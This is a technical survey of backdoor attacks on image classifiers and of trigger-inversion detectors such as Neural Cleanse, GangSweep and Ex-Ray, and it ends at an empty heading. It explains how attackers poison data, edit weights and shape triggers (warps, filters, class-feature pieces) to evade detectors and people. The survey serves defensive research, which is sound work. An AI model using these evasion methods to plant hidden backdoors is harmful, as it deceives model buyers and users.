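# Mechanism-agnostic backdoor detection with learned trigger generators

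## Backdoor triggers and detectors that assume their form

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. An image classifier with a backdoor handles ordinary pictures about as well as one without. When a picture contains a change that the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen answer, called the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign detector that labelled 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a detector trained without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent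 confidence.

A test on clean images will not reveal such a backdoor, and many organisations run networks they did not train. Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine a trained model for signs of a trigger. Some use trigger inversion, which reconstructs a working trigger from the model without an example of the real one. This search needs some description of what a trigger looks like. A mechanism-specific detector assumes a particular trigger mechanism, meaning the operation that puts the trigger into the image, such as pasting a patch. A mechanism-agnostic detector should work for any such operation. From 2022, several groups tried to build one by training a second network, a trigger generator, to produce the triggers. They wanted to overcome the limits of mechanism-specific detectors, the best known of which is Neural Cleanse.

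### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues stamped the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, gave the copies the label they wanted the model to produce, and trained on the enlarged set. The network learns to connect the trigger with the label because nothing else about the copies predicts it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and could make the network label any digit as any other. The attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

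An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned training examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recogniser with about 600,000 training images. With around 50 poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was above 90 per cent. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, so a single dishonest member of a data-collection team could carry out the attack.

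Wrongly labelled images reveal a backdoor attack to anyone who looks through the training set. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, avoided this by altering only images that already belonged to the target class and keeping their labels. This approach needs more poisoned images than attacks that change labels, and on digits it weakened quickly once they altered less than a fifth of the target class.

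An attacker who controls the model has further options. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that targets a trained network and does not use the original training data. The attacker selects a few internal neurons, crafts a trigger that strongly excites them, and retrains part of the network so that this excitation leads to the target class. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edit the weights directly, without poisoning any data. Screening the training set would not detect either attack.

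Attacks also differ in which classes they connect. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model assign images from every other class to a single target class. A one-to-one attack has one source class and one target class, so ten classes allow 90 such pairs (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*). In an all-to-all attack, every class is both a source and a target. Usually class y is mapped to class y + 1 and the last class to the first, so a 3 with the trigger is classified as a 4. All-to-one is the standard case in experiments, and most detectors start by assuming it.

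### What the triggers do to an image

The same handful of trigger mechanisms recurs in nearly every test of a detector.

- A patch overwrites a small fixed area with a fixed pattern. This is the BadNets trigger of Gu and colleagues.
- A blend mixes the whole image with a second picture k, so that x′ = a·k + (1 − a)·x. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise. They suggest a faint mix in the training images, where someone might notice it, and a stronger one at the time of attack, because success rises with a.
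- A sinusoidal signal (SIG) adds faint vertical stripes. Barni and colleagues add Δ·sin(2πjf/w) to every pixel in column j of an image w pixels wide. On traffic signs they took Δ = 20, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and f = 6 waves across the image.
- A filter restyles the whole picture. Liu and colleagues used two from Instagram: Nashville, which makes the image yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it black and white with a bluish undertone.
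- A warp bends the image slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, draw random shifts on a coarse grid, usually four points by four, and smooth them into a field that covers the image. Each output pixel then takes its value from a slightly displaced position in the original. The field is the same for every image.
- Colour quantisation reduces the number of shades. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, keep 5 bits per colour channel by default, which leaves 32 levels, and move every value to the nearest one. Dithering then spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels to hide visible bands.
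- An input-dependent trigger changes with the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a network that draws a new pattern for each image, and train the classifier to ignore a pattern made for a different one. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), usually shortened to ISSBA, also gives each image its own trigger, too faint to see. The BppAttack paper of Wang and colleagues explains that ISSBA makes its triggers with trained auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it.

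Researchers designed the later trigger mechanisms partly to fool people as well as software. Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how each attack worked, then showed them a mixture of clean and triggered traffic signs. The participants misjudged 28 per cent of the images in the warp test and at most 7.7 per cent in the tests of older attacks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with quantised images, the error rate was 49.4 per cent, about the rate expected from random guessing.

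### What the detector has to work with

The defender in this literature has received a finished model without its training data and wants to know whether to trust it. Li and colleagues point out that a company or government may buy a model without rights to the data, and that the data for an old system may be lost. The defender also does not know whether a backdoor exists, which class it targets or what its trigger looks like.

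The defender has the model, including its weights, and a few correctly labelled clean images. With the weights, the defender can compute gradients to find which small changes to any input would push the output towards a given class. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) allows ten clean images per class, and Li and colleagues use the same number. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, that comes to 100 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. A hundred images are far too few to train a good replacement model, but they can be enough to test whether a candidate trigger works.

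This is a harder position than being able to clean the data before training, but it is more general because it covers both poisoned data and tampered weights. A detector of this kind can work before the attacker uses the backdoor, unlike a filter that inspects inputs as they arrive.

### Neural Cleanse, step by step

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known detector, looks for the smallest change to the pictures that makes a classifier assign them all to a given class. It then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change. Making a clean classifier call every picture an airplane takes a large change, but if the classifier has a backdoor that leads to "airplane", a small one is enough, because the attacker's trigger is itself such a change.

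They begin by fixing the form of the trigger:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the clean image, x′ the triggered one, t a pattern of colours and m a mask. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, shared by its three colour channels. Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. Attackers at the time used only 0 and 1. Allowing intermediate values makes the formula smooth, so gradient descent can adjust m and t a little at a time.

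For a candidate target class c, the search then minimises, over the available clean images,

ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is the classification loss (cross-entropy), which is low when the model f assigns the triggered image to class c. The second is the sum of all the mask values, a soft count of the pixels that the trigger overwrites. Without this penalty, the search would succeed for every class without revealing whether the model has a backdoor, for instance by painting a large airplane over the image. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search to make the trigger as small as possible while it still sends more than 99 per cent of the images to c.

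Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class, which makes it a class scan, and get one mask size per class. They then use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a single extreme value barely affects, to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. They compute each mask size's distance from the median size, take the median of those distances, and multiply it by 1.4826. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The MAD score of a class is its mask size's distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. They call a class infected if its score exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

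Suppose that a scan of a ten-class model has produced these mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | MAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 95 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 98 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 102 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 104 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 106 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 110 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 115 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 20 | 81 | 9.9 |

Sorted by size, the two middle values are 100 and 102, so the median is 101. The two middle distances from the median are 5 and 6, so the median distance is 5.5 and the scaled deviation is about 8.15. Class 9 lies 81 below the median, and 81 divided by 8.15 is about 9.9, far beyond the threshold. The detector reports a backdoor with class 9 as its target and returns the mask and pattern. However, the threshold is relative, and in this model the detector would flag any mask smaller than about 85 because the other nine classes happen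 to lie close together.

In the original tests, the method separated the six backdoored models, which all scored above 3, from their clean counterparts, which all scored below 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets. Chance would account for that many, because about 2.3 per cent of values on a normal curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, or about 29 of 1,283 classes.

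The recovered triggers were often close to the real ones. Inversion recovered a 16-pixel patch on traffic signs as a mask of size 14.7 in the right corner of the image. For a model backdoored through its internal neurons, the true trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but inversion returned a mask of size 311 in another part of the image. Inversion finds a change that works, which may not be one the attacker had in mind.

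Scanning time grows with the number of classes. Scanning the face recogniser took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in all on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison. At 14.6 seconds each, scanning all 1.6 million source and target pairs in that model for a one-to-one backdoor would take about nine months.

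The method has limits even for patches. Liu and colleagues, who were presenting a rival detector, tested it on CIFAR-10 models and found that it caught every trigger covering up to 4 per cent of the image and none covering more than 6 per cent. Detection also depends on how much data the search is given. The original tests used the whole training set, which the defender described above does not have. For triggers of 6 per cent, Liu and colleagues report a detection rate of about 67 per cent with all 50,000 training images and 20 per cent with one image per class. The search can also settle on a real feature of the target class. In one backdoored model, it found the trigger on 60 per cent of its random starts and something that looked like an airplane's wing on the other 40 per cent.

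### Why a fixed mask and pattern cannot express a warp or a filter

The Neural Cleanse formula applies one mask and one pattern to all images. At each pixel and colour channel, the new value is therefore a fixed mixture of the old value and a constant. It does not depend on neighbouring pixels or the other two colour channels. The weight on the old value, 1 − m, is at most 1.

The formula can describe a white patch because the pixels under it become the same white in every image. Warps are harder to describe because the resulting pixels depend on parts of the image that the formula doesn't include. A common explanation for the trouble with warps and filters is that they change pixels by different amounts in different images, but patches do this too, as Li and colleagues point out: a white patch changes a dark pixel a lot and a pale one hardly at all.

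The mask formula cannot reproduce a warp that reads each pixel from half a step to the right, which averages the pixel with its right-hand neighbour. If a pixel is 100 in two photographs, and its neighbour is 200 in the first and 0 in the second, the warp changes the pixel to 150 in the first and 50 in the second. The mask formula must give the pixel the same new value in both photographs, whatever m and t are, because it started at 100 in both.

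A filter that raises contrast breaks a different restriction. If the filter doubles every value's distance from 125, a pixel that is 100 in one image and 150 in another becomes 75 and 175, so the gap between the two values grows from 50 to 100. Under the formula, the gap would be (1 − m) times 50, which cannot exceed 50. The formula also cannot express Gotham's conversion to black and white, because the new red value depends on the old green and blue values. It can express a filter that only fades the picture towards one colour, because that is a blend, but the mask would still be large. A blend with a = 0.2 over an image of 32 by 32 pixels has a mask size of 205, compared with 16 for a patch of four by four pixels.

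Quantisation rounds each value up or down to its nearest level, and the formula's closest approximation is to leave the image unchanged. Nguyen and Tran do use the formula to build the triggers for their input-aware attack, but they change the pattern for every image, so there is no single small pattern for the search to find.

Neural Cleanse can still detect a warp, because inversion only has to find some small change with the same effect as the attacker's trigger, and a carelessly trained model may have one. When Nguyen and Tran tested their own attack, models trained in the ordinary way on warped images had learned stray pixel-level traces of the warping, and Neural Cleanse caught them with a pattern of scattered dots. Nguyen and Tran then added a "noise mode", in which they added random noise to the warp for about a fifth of the training images and kept the correct label, so that only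 the exact warp would set off the backdoor. After that, the patterns Neural Cleanse found for the target class were about as large as those for a clean model, and it did not flag the models. Neural Cleanse therefore misses a warp when its formula cannot express the trigger and the attacker also takes care to leave no patch-like substitute. In the later UNICORN experiments of Wang and colleagues, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered worked far less well on models with filter and warp backdoors than on models with patch backdoors.

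Li and colleagues reject the idea of writing a separate formula for each mechanism and running all the detectors side by side. An attacker can edit digital images with any mathematical operation, so such a collection would take a lot of computation and still miss the next new operation.

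## The first learned trigger generators

Neural Cleanse directly adjusts the values of one mask and one pattern. Starting in 2019, several groups replaced those values with the output of a trained network, called a trigger generator. At first, they wanted to scan models without clean data, cover many classes at once, or find several triggers in one model, rather than detect warps or filters.

The triggers a detector can represent depend on whether its generator receives the image and on what the detector does with the output, so a learned generator alone does not make a detector mechanism-agnostic. A detector that always pastes or adds the output in the same way can represent only triggers that work that way. If the generator outputs a perturbation without receiving the image, and the detector adds that perturbation to every image, each pixel changes by the same amount every time. No amount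 of training would let this detector reproduce the warp described earlier, which brightened a pixel in one photograph and darkened the same pixel in another.

### A perturbation that ignores the image

In their 2019 paper *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues trained a single generator to cover every class of a model. They assumed a defender who has no clean images and can only submit inputs and read the model's confidence scores. Their detector therefore first makes substitute data from the model. It adjusts an input by gradient descent until the model assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence, and repeats this for every class.

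The generator G takes random noise z and a target class t, and outputs a perturbation the size of the image:

x′ = x + G(z, t)

The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The main term is low when the model assigns x′ to class t. A size term, max(0, |G(z, t)| − threshold), penalises the perturbation only when the sum of its absolute values exceeds a limit set by the defender. The third term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell real data from generated data. Here the classifier under test replaces the second network and its weights stay fixed, so the two do not compete. Chen and colleagues weight the three terms so that the perturbations reach an ASR of at least 95 per cent. They call the method black-box, although gradient descent on these losses would ordinarily pass through the classifier and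 so require its weights.

DeepInspect then looks for a class with an unusually small perturbation. It uses a variant of the MAD score that measures spread only among the classes below the median, and flags any class that scores above 2. Five backdoored models, with patch or watermark triggers, scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and all clean models scored below 2. Chen and colleagues also built digit classifiers in which one trigger led to several target classes. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three or five targets out of ten but missed it with seven, probably because the median class was also a target.

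On traffic signs, DeepInspect found patches of every size tested, while Neural Cleanse missed three sizes. However, both detectors used the substitute images, and Chen and colleagues report that they performed comparably on real clean data. The generator may therefore be more accurate only when the defender has no data. It also saves time when there are many classes. DeepInspect was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser with 2,622 classes, though it was slower on a digit recogniser with ten. But a later paper from the same group, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), describes DeepInspect's drawback as a sharp rise in running time on large models.

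*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang et al., 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes DeepInspect as similar to Neural Cleanse, except that a generative network proposes the triggers. DeepInspect is still mechanism-specific because it assumes that the trigger is a fixed addition. Its formula is narrower than the mask formula in one respect, because a fixed addition cannot reproduce a grey patch with the value 128, which adds 28 to a pixel of 100 and subtracts 72 from a pixel of 200. DeepInspect can still catch patches because it needs to find only some small addition that sets off the backdoor.

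### A distribution of patches

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with a three-by-three-pixel patch, then ran trigger inversion repeatedly from different random starts. The recovered patches formed a continuous set, and many had a higher ASR than the attacker's own. If a defender retrains the model to ignore just one of them, the attacker's patch may still work, so Qiao and colleagues trained generators to recover the whole range of working patches.

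Ordinary generative models learn from examples of what they should produce, but the defender has no examples of working patches. The defender can only test a patch p on the model and measure its ASR, F(p). The max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) uses these tests to build a distribution over patches. It sets a series of ASR thresholds and, for each one, trains a separate generator to spread its output evenly over all patches whose ASR exceeds that threshold. These sets are nested, since any patch with an ASR above 0.9 also has one above 0.8.

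MESA builds the staircase by stacking the sets. With N equally spaced thresholds, it weights the generators so that each adds a layer of height 1/N over its own set. If N is 10, a patch with an ASR of 0.73 lies in the seven sets with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, so its layers add up to 0.7. The error is always less than 1/N, so more thresholds give a closer fit.

For a threshold β, the generator minimises

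max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H(G(z))

The first term is zero once the patches pass the threshold. H is the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how widely the patches spread, and a second network estimates it. With a small α, the generator returns the same few patches repeatedly. With a very large α, its patches spread beyond the set and the average ASR drops. Training uses the model's confidence in the target class instead of the ASR, which has no usable gradient. Qiao and colleagues used only three thresholds (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9) and either took one generator or mixed all three equally, so their experiments approximate the full staircase only coarsely.

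Each generator turns random noise into a patch of 27 numbers, three colour values for each of nine pixels, and the detector pastes the patch over a random spot in the image. MESA repeats this for every class and flags any class for which the patches' attack success rate (ASR) exceeds a chosen threshold. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which cover all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour inversions are treated as equivalent. The generated patches had an average ASR of at least 94.3 per cent for the true target class and at most 5.8 per cent for the others.

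That gap is probably due largely to MESA's assumption that the trigger is a patch of known size and fixed shape, since nine pixels are usually too few to push a clean class's images into another class. A defender who allowed a much larger patch might find one that worked for every class. MESA's clearer benefit was in repair. After the model was retrained with patches from the generator for β = 0.9, the attacker's patch had an ASR of 5.9 per cent in the worst case, compared with more than 51 per cent after retraining with a single recovered patch.

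MESA is the most mechanism-specific of these early detectors. Qiao and colleagues suggest giving each pixel a transparency value so that the generator could produce any shape up to a maximum size. This would in effect restore Neural Cleanse's mask, but the generator still could not produce a warp. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later defence, BAERASER, that reconstructs triggers with MESA and then trains the model to forget them.

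Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested MESA with BAERASER's improvements in *Isolate Trigger*, which presents a rival detector. On traffic signs, MESA identified 19 per cent of the target classes when the trigger was stripes across the whole image. It did no better with an ordinary patch, so the trigger's form cannot be the only reason for the poor result. MESA also took about 13 times as long per image as Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser.

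### A perturbation computed from the image

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, gave the generator the image as its input:

x′ = x + G(x)

GangSweep addresses models with several triggers, where Neural Cleanse tends to stop once it has found one that works. It trains a separate image-to-image network as the generator for each class. The loss adds the size of the perturbation to a penalty that falls to zero once the target class outscores all the others. The weight on the penalty switches between 2 and ½ during training, depending on which term is larger.

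GangSweep judges a class by whether a perturbation made for one image also works on others, rather than by the perturbation's size. It adds the perturbation to other images of the same class as the first. If more than 90 per cent of them are then classified as the target class, the target class is suspect. In a digit classifier with a backdoor leading to 8, the generator produced nearly the same mark for a 2 and a 6, and the mark resembled the attacker's trigger. When the target was the clean class 0, it produced quite different marks for the two digits.

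Some clean classes also pass this persistence test. In a CIFAR-10 model with four triggers and one target class, four of the ten classes passed. GangSweep therefore also measures how the perturbation changes the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. A real trigger should change them by a similar amount in every image and raise the highest logit by a lot. GangSweep averages the MAD scores for these two properties and flags any class whose average is above 2. In the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only the true target class, which scored 2.27.

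Zhu and colleagues compared GangSweep with Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models, using a Firefox logo as the trigger. Both detectors use a threshold of 2.

| Logo used as the trigger | GangSweep score | Neural Cleanse score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12 × 12 pixels | 8.47 | 1.8 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
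| Whole image, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 |

GangSweep detected all eight backdoors, but only narrowly when the logo was most transparent. Zhu and colleagues also used large validation sets of 1,000 to 12,630 images, whereas later work allows only a hundred on CIFAR-10.

Adding the output to the image is less of a restriction here than in DeepInspect, because if G(x) is the difference between a warped image and the original, x + G(x) is exactly the warped image. Two other choices keep GangSweep mechanism-specific. First, Zhu and colleagues scale the perturbation to values between 0 and 1 before adding it, which, taken literally, means the generator can only brighten pixels. Second, the persistence test assumes that a perturbation made for one image will work on another. The difference left by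 a warp follows the edges in one photograph, so adding it to a second photograph produces ghostly outlines and no warp. The test should work even less well for input-aware triggers, because each pattern works only on its own image.

Stripes suit GangSweep better because they change a given pixel by the same amount in every image. In the retest by Sun and colleagues, GangSweep identified 81 per cent of the target classes on traffic signs with a stripe trigger, compared with 10 per cent for Neural Cleanse. On digits it identified 78 per cent, but its accuracy over all classes was 53 per cent and the recovered triggers worked on 6 per cent of images. It may have found many of the digit targets by flagging too many classes.

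### A generator that outputs the whole image

Zheng, Hua and Zhang (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks with Dynamic and Invisible Triggers*, designed their detector for triggers that differ from image to image. They argue that earlier detectors, including GangSweep, all assume one universal trigger. Their generator takes a clean image and returns the complete triggered image:

x′ = G(x)

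The detector has no mask and no separate step of pasting or adding. G is a UNet, an image-to-image network that shrinks and re-expands its input, with direct links between layers of equal resolution. Zheng and colleagues first train it to reproduce its input for 20 passes through the data, then use the result as the starting point for a separate generator for each class. The loss for class t is

0.1·CE(t, f(x′)) + MSE(x, x′) + 0.1·LPIPS(x, x′)

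CE is the same cross-entropy loss as in Neural Cleanse, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. LPIPS compares the images using features from another trained network, which makes it more sensitive to overall appearance. When Zheng and colleagues left out LPIPS, some generators kept the image's texture but changed its colours a lot.

The detector uses Neural Cleanse's decision rule but replaces the mask size with the average total pixel change that each generator makes. Zheng and colleagues used 1 per cent of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, and ran the detector ten times on each of seven models with WaNet's warp backdoor. It flagged the true target class in 68 of the 70 runs, and flagged no other class in 55 of them. Neural Cleanse flagged the target in 17.

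The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Zheng and colleagues report only average scores for the clean models, and the average for one traffic-sign classifier was 1.99. This is so close to the threshold that some of the ten runs may well have crossed it.

This detector's design is mechanism-agnostic, since a network that outputs the whole image can in principle filter or warp it as easily as paste a patch. But the loss and the decision rule both rely on the attacker's trigger changing the image only slightly. This is true of WaNet, the only attack in the experiments. A filter such as Gotham changes nearly every pixel. A generator that reproduced it might therefore change images as much for the target class as other generators do for clean classes, and the detector would then miss the backdoor.

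## Why a UNet can express many triggers, and why it must be constrained

Like Zheng and colleagues, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) used a UNet as the trigger generator in their detector FeatureRE, presented in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Much the same group used two in UNICORN. A UNet is flexible enough to imitate many kinds of trigger, but also to make a model that has no backdoor misclassify inputs. A detector therefore has to restrict the generator, and each restriction reintroduces an assumption about the attacker.

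### How a UNet works

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed *U-Net* to outline cells in microscope images. The network has to classify each pixel from its surroundings and still place the outlines exactly. A shrinking path of layers gathers information from increasingly large parts of the image, and an expanding path then returns to a fine resolution.

Each stage of the shrinking path begins with two convolutions. A convolution computes each new value as a weighted sum over a three-by-three neighbourhood in all channels, with the same weights at every position. After each convolution, the network replaces negative values with zero. After the second, it also keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the height and width. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles with each of the four reductions, to 1,024 at the bottom. If the convolutions pad the edges,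 a 32 by 32 image shrinks to 16 by 16, then 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2. The values at the bottom depend on nearly the whole image but hold little exact information about where each detail was.

The expanding path has four stages that each double the height and width and halve the number of channels. Each stage then uses two convolutions to combine the result with a copy of the values that the shrinking path computed at the same resolution. A last convolution turns the 64 channels at each pixel into the output, which is three colour values in a trigger generator and was a score for each kind of tissue in Ronneberger and colleagues' network.

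The direct links, which carry the copies, make the UNet suitable for triggers because a triggered image is mostly the original image. Through the topmost link, the picture passes from input to output in five convolutions at full resolution, so the network can easily learn to reproduce it. The deeper layers can then add a small change that depends on what the picture shows. Without the links, the network would have to reconstruct every edge from the two-by-two grid at the bottom.

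Many trigger mechanisms correspond to simple operations in such a network. The half-pixel shift that the mask formula could not express takes a single convolution, with a weight of 0.5 on the pixel and 0.5 on its right-hand neighbour. Converting an image to black and white takes a weighted sum of the three colour channels. Several layers can approximate the steps of colour quantisation, and the deeper layers can supply a pattern that changes with the image. A patch in a fixed corner is less natural for a UNet, because convolutions apply the same weights everywhere. To place the patch, the network needs some clue to position, such as the padding at the image's edge.

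This flexibility requires many parameters. For a 32 by 32 colour image, Neural Cleanse has 4,096, with 1,024 in the mask and 3,072 in the pattern. The UNet that Ronneberger and colleagues describe has about 31 million weights, some 7,500 times as many. A detector can use a narrower UNet, but even one with an eighth of the channels in every layer would have about half a million. The defender's 100 CIFAR-10 images contain only 307,200 colour values. A generator of either size could in principle memorise a separate change for each image, so researchers measure the inverted ASR, the success rate of the reconstructed trigger on images that were not used in the search.

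### Clean models have working triggers too

A high inverted ASR rules out memorisation but does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained generators to fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers by changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the generator received the image, its changes sent 89.1 per cent of the validation images to the chosen class, averaged over ten randomly chosen classes. A single pattern added to every image still reached 52.0 per cent. A detector that flagged every model with an ASR above 80 per cent, the threshold in FeatureRE, would flag this clean classifier.

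Poursaeed and colleagues obtained those two results with a different image-to-image network, which did better than a UNet in most of their experiments. But they also used a UNet to make a single pattern that changed a clean classifier's answer on 93.9 per cent of images. The pattern only had to change the answer, which is easier than changing it to a particular class.

Finding many working triggers is no better evidence of a backdoor than finding one. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a generator that turns random noise into a distribution of patterns, each of which fools a given model on most images. A clean model can therefore have a continuous set of working patterns, like the set of patches Qiao and colleagues found in a backdoored model.

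The size of the change often separates the two cases. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) searched for a small universal change for each class of a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. The change for the true target class had a size of 4.49, while the others averaged 53.76. Neural Cleanse relies on the same gap. The gap is less dependable when the attacker's own trigger alters the whole image, because the detector must then allow large changes for every class, and these also work on clean models.

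Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, measured how often this happens. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant, counting only those no larger than the planted versions. They found 315, with at least one in every model. One was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the picture, which made the model assign 93.8 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class.

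On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the average ASR depended strongly on the form of the trigger:

| Form of trigger | Average ASR in clean models |
|---|---|
| Patch | 88% |
| Blend | 86% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 69% |
| Filter | 68% |
| Input-aware pattern | 58% |
| Warp | 32% |

Tao and colleagues used 100 images for most of these searches, the same number assumed to be available to many detectors, but needed several thousand for the input-aware search. They attribute the low figure for warps to the way WaNet bends lines, which does not occur in ordinary photographs. A working warp is therefore better evidence of tampering than a working patch, although a more powerful search might find more natural warps.

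These triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once and then tried them on models with other designs. Most still had an ASR above 70 per cent. Models trained on the same photographs probably pick up the same superficial cues, which a trigger can imitate.

A detector that searches more widely will find more triggers in clean models. Tao and colleagues tried a fixed change to the image's spatial frequencies (how quickly brightness varies across the image), a form of trigger that none of the attacks in their study had used. They found working triggers of this kind in 20 clean models, with an average ASR of 89.4 per cent. Mechanism-specific detectors would miss these triggers, which is an advantage if the aim is to detect tampering, because these models had not been tampered with.

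Whether such a finding is a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Tao and colleagues argue that a natural trigger is as dangerous as a planted one because an attacker can exploit either, so their definition of a backdoor ignores how it arose. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether a model is safe to use. But a detector that flags all 56 models cannot help a buyer choose between them or show which supplier was dishonest. Most experiments on detectors also count an alarm on a clean model as an error.

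### Separating planted triggers from class features

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents Ex-Ray, a method meant to tell the two kinds of trigger apart. Ex-Ray examines triggers that another detector has already recovered. It assumes that a trigger in a clean model usually works by imitating the target class, or by hiding what distinguishes the original class from it. If a pattern makes a clean model classify cats as birds, it should alter the same internal features that distinguish real cats from real birds. A planted trigger should alter different features.

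To find the features that distinguish two sets of images, Ex-Ray splits the classifier at a hidden layer. Let g be the part up to that layer and h the rest, and take a cat image v and a bird image t. The method looks for the smallest mask M over the feature maps, the channels of the hidden layer, that satisfies two conditions:

h(M·g(v) + (1 − M)·g(t)) = cat

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = bird

Swapping the marked features between the cat and the bird must make the model classify the cat as "bird" and the bird as "cat". Liu and colleagues require the swap to work in both directions because a pattern can change the model's answer from "cat" to "bird" by suppressing cat features, without adding any bird features. A one-way test could therefore mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. The search allows mask values between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can find the mask, and it uses random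 pairs of images instead of a single pair.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, M₁, from clean cats and clean birds. It computes another, M₂, from clean cats and the same cats with the recovered trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β·min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

Suppose the layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.1). A trigger with M₂ = (0.7, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) overlaps M₁ by 1.3, which is all of the smaller mask, so it is natural. A trigger with M₂ = (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8) overlaps M₁ by only 0.2 out of 1.8, which suggests it was planted. Because both masks come from an imperfect search, Ex-Ray also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other. The model is clean if all its recovered triggers are natural.

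Liu and colleagues added this check to ABS, an existing detector. They tested it on models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. For patch and filter triggers, the check removed 78 to 100 per cent of the false alarms but raised the number of missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent. They also tested composite backdoors, in which the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a butterfly that makes the model call a cat a bird. On CIFAR-10, ABS alone flagged 13 of 20 clean models and 16 of 20 backdoored ones. With the check, it flagged 3 clean models and 17 backdoored ones.

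An attacker can evade the check by building the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by using pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the class "dog". They detected all ten backdoored models when the piece covered 80 or 120 pixels, eight at 160 and five at 200. The largest piece also made clean models answer "dog" for 70 per cent of images, so they argue that using it is hardly different from showing the model a dog. That argument is weaker for the 160-pixel piece, which covered less than a sixth of the image but still escaped detection in two models.

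### What each constraint assumes

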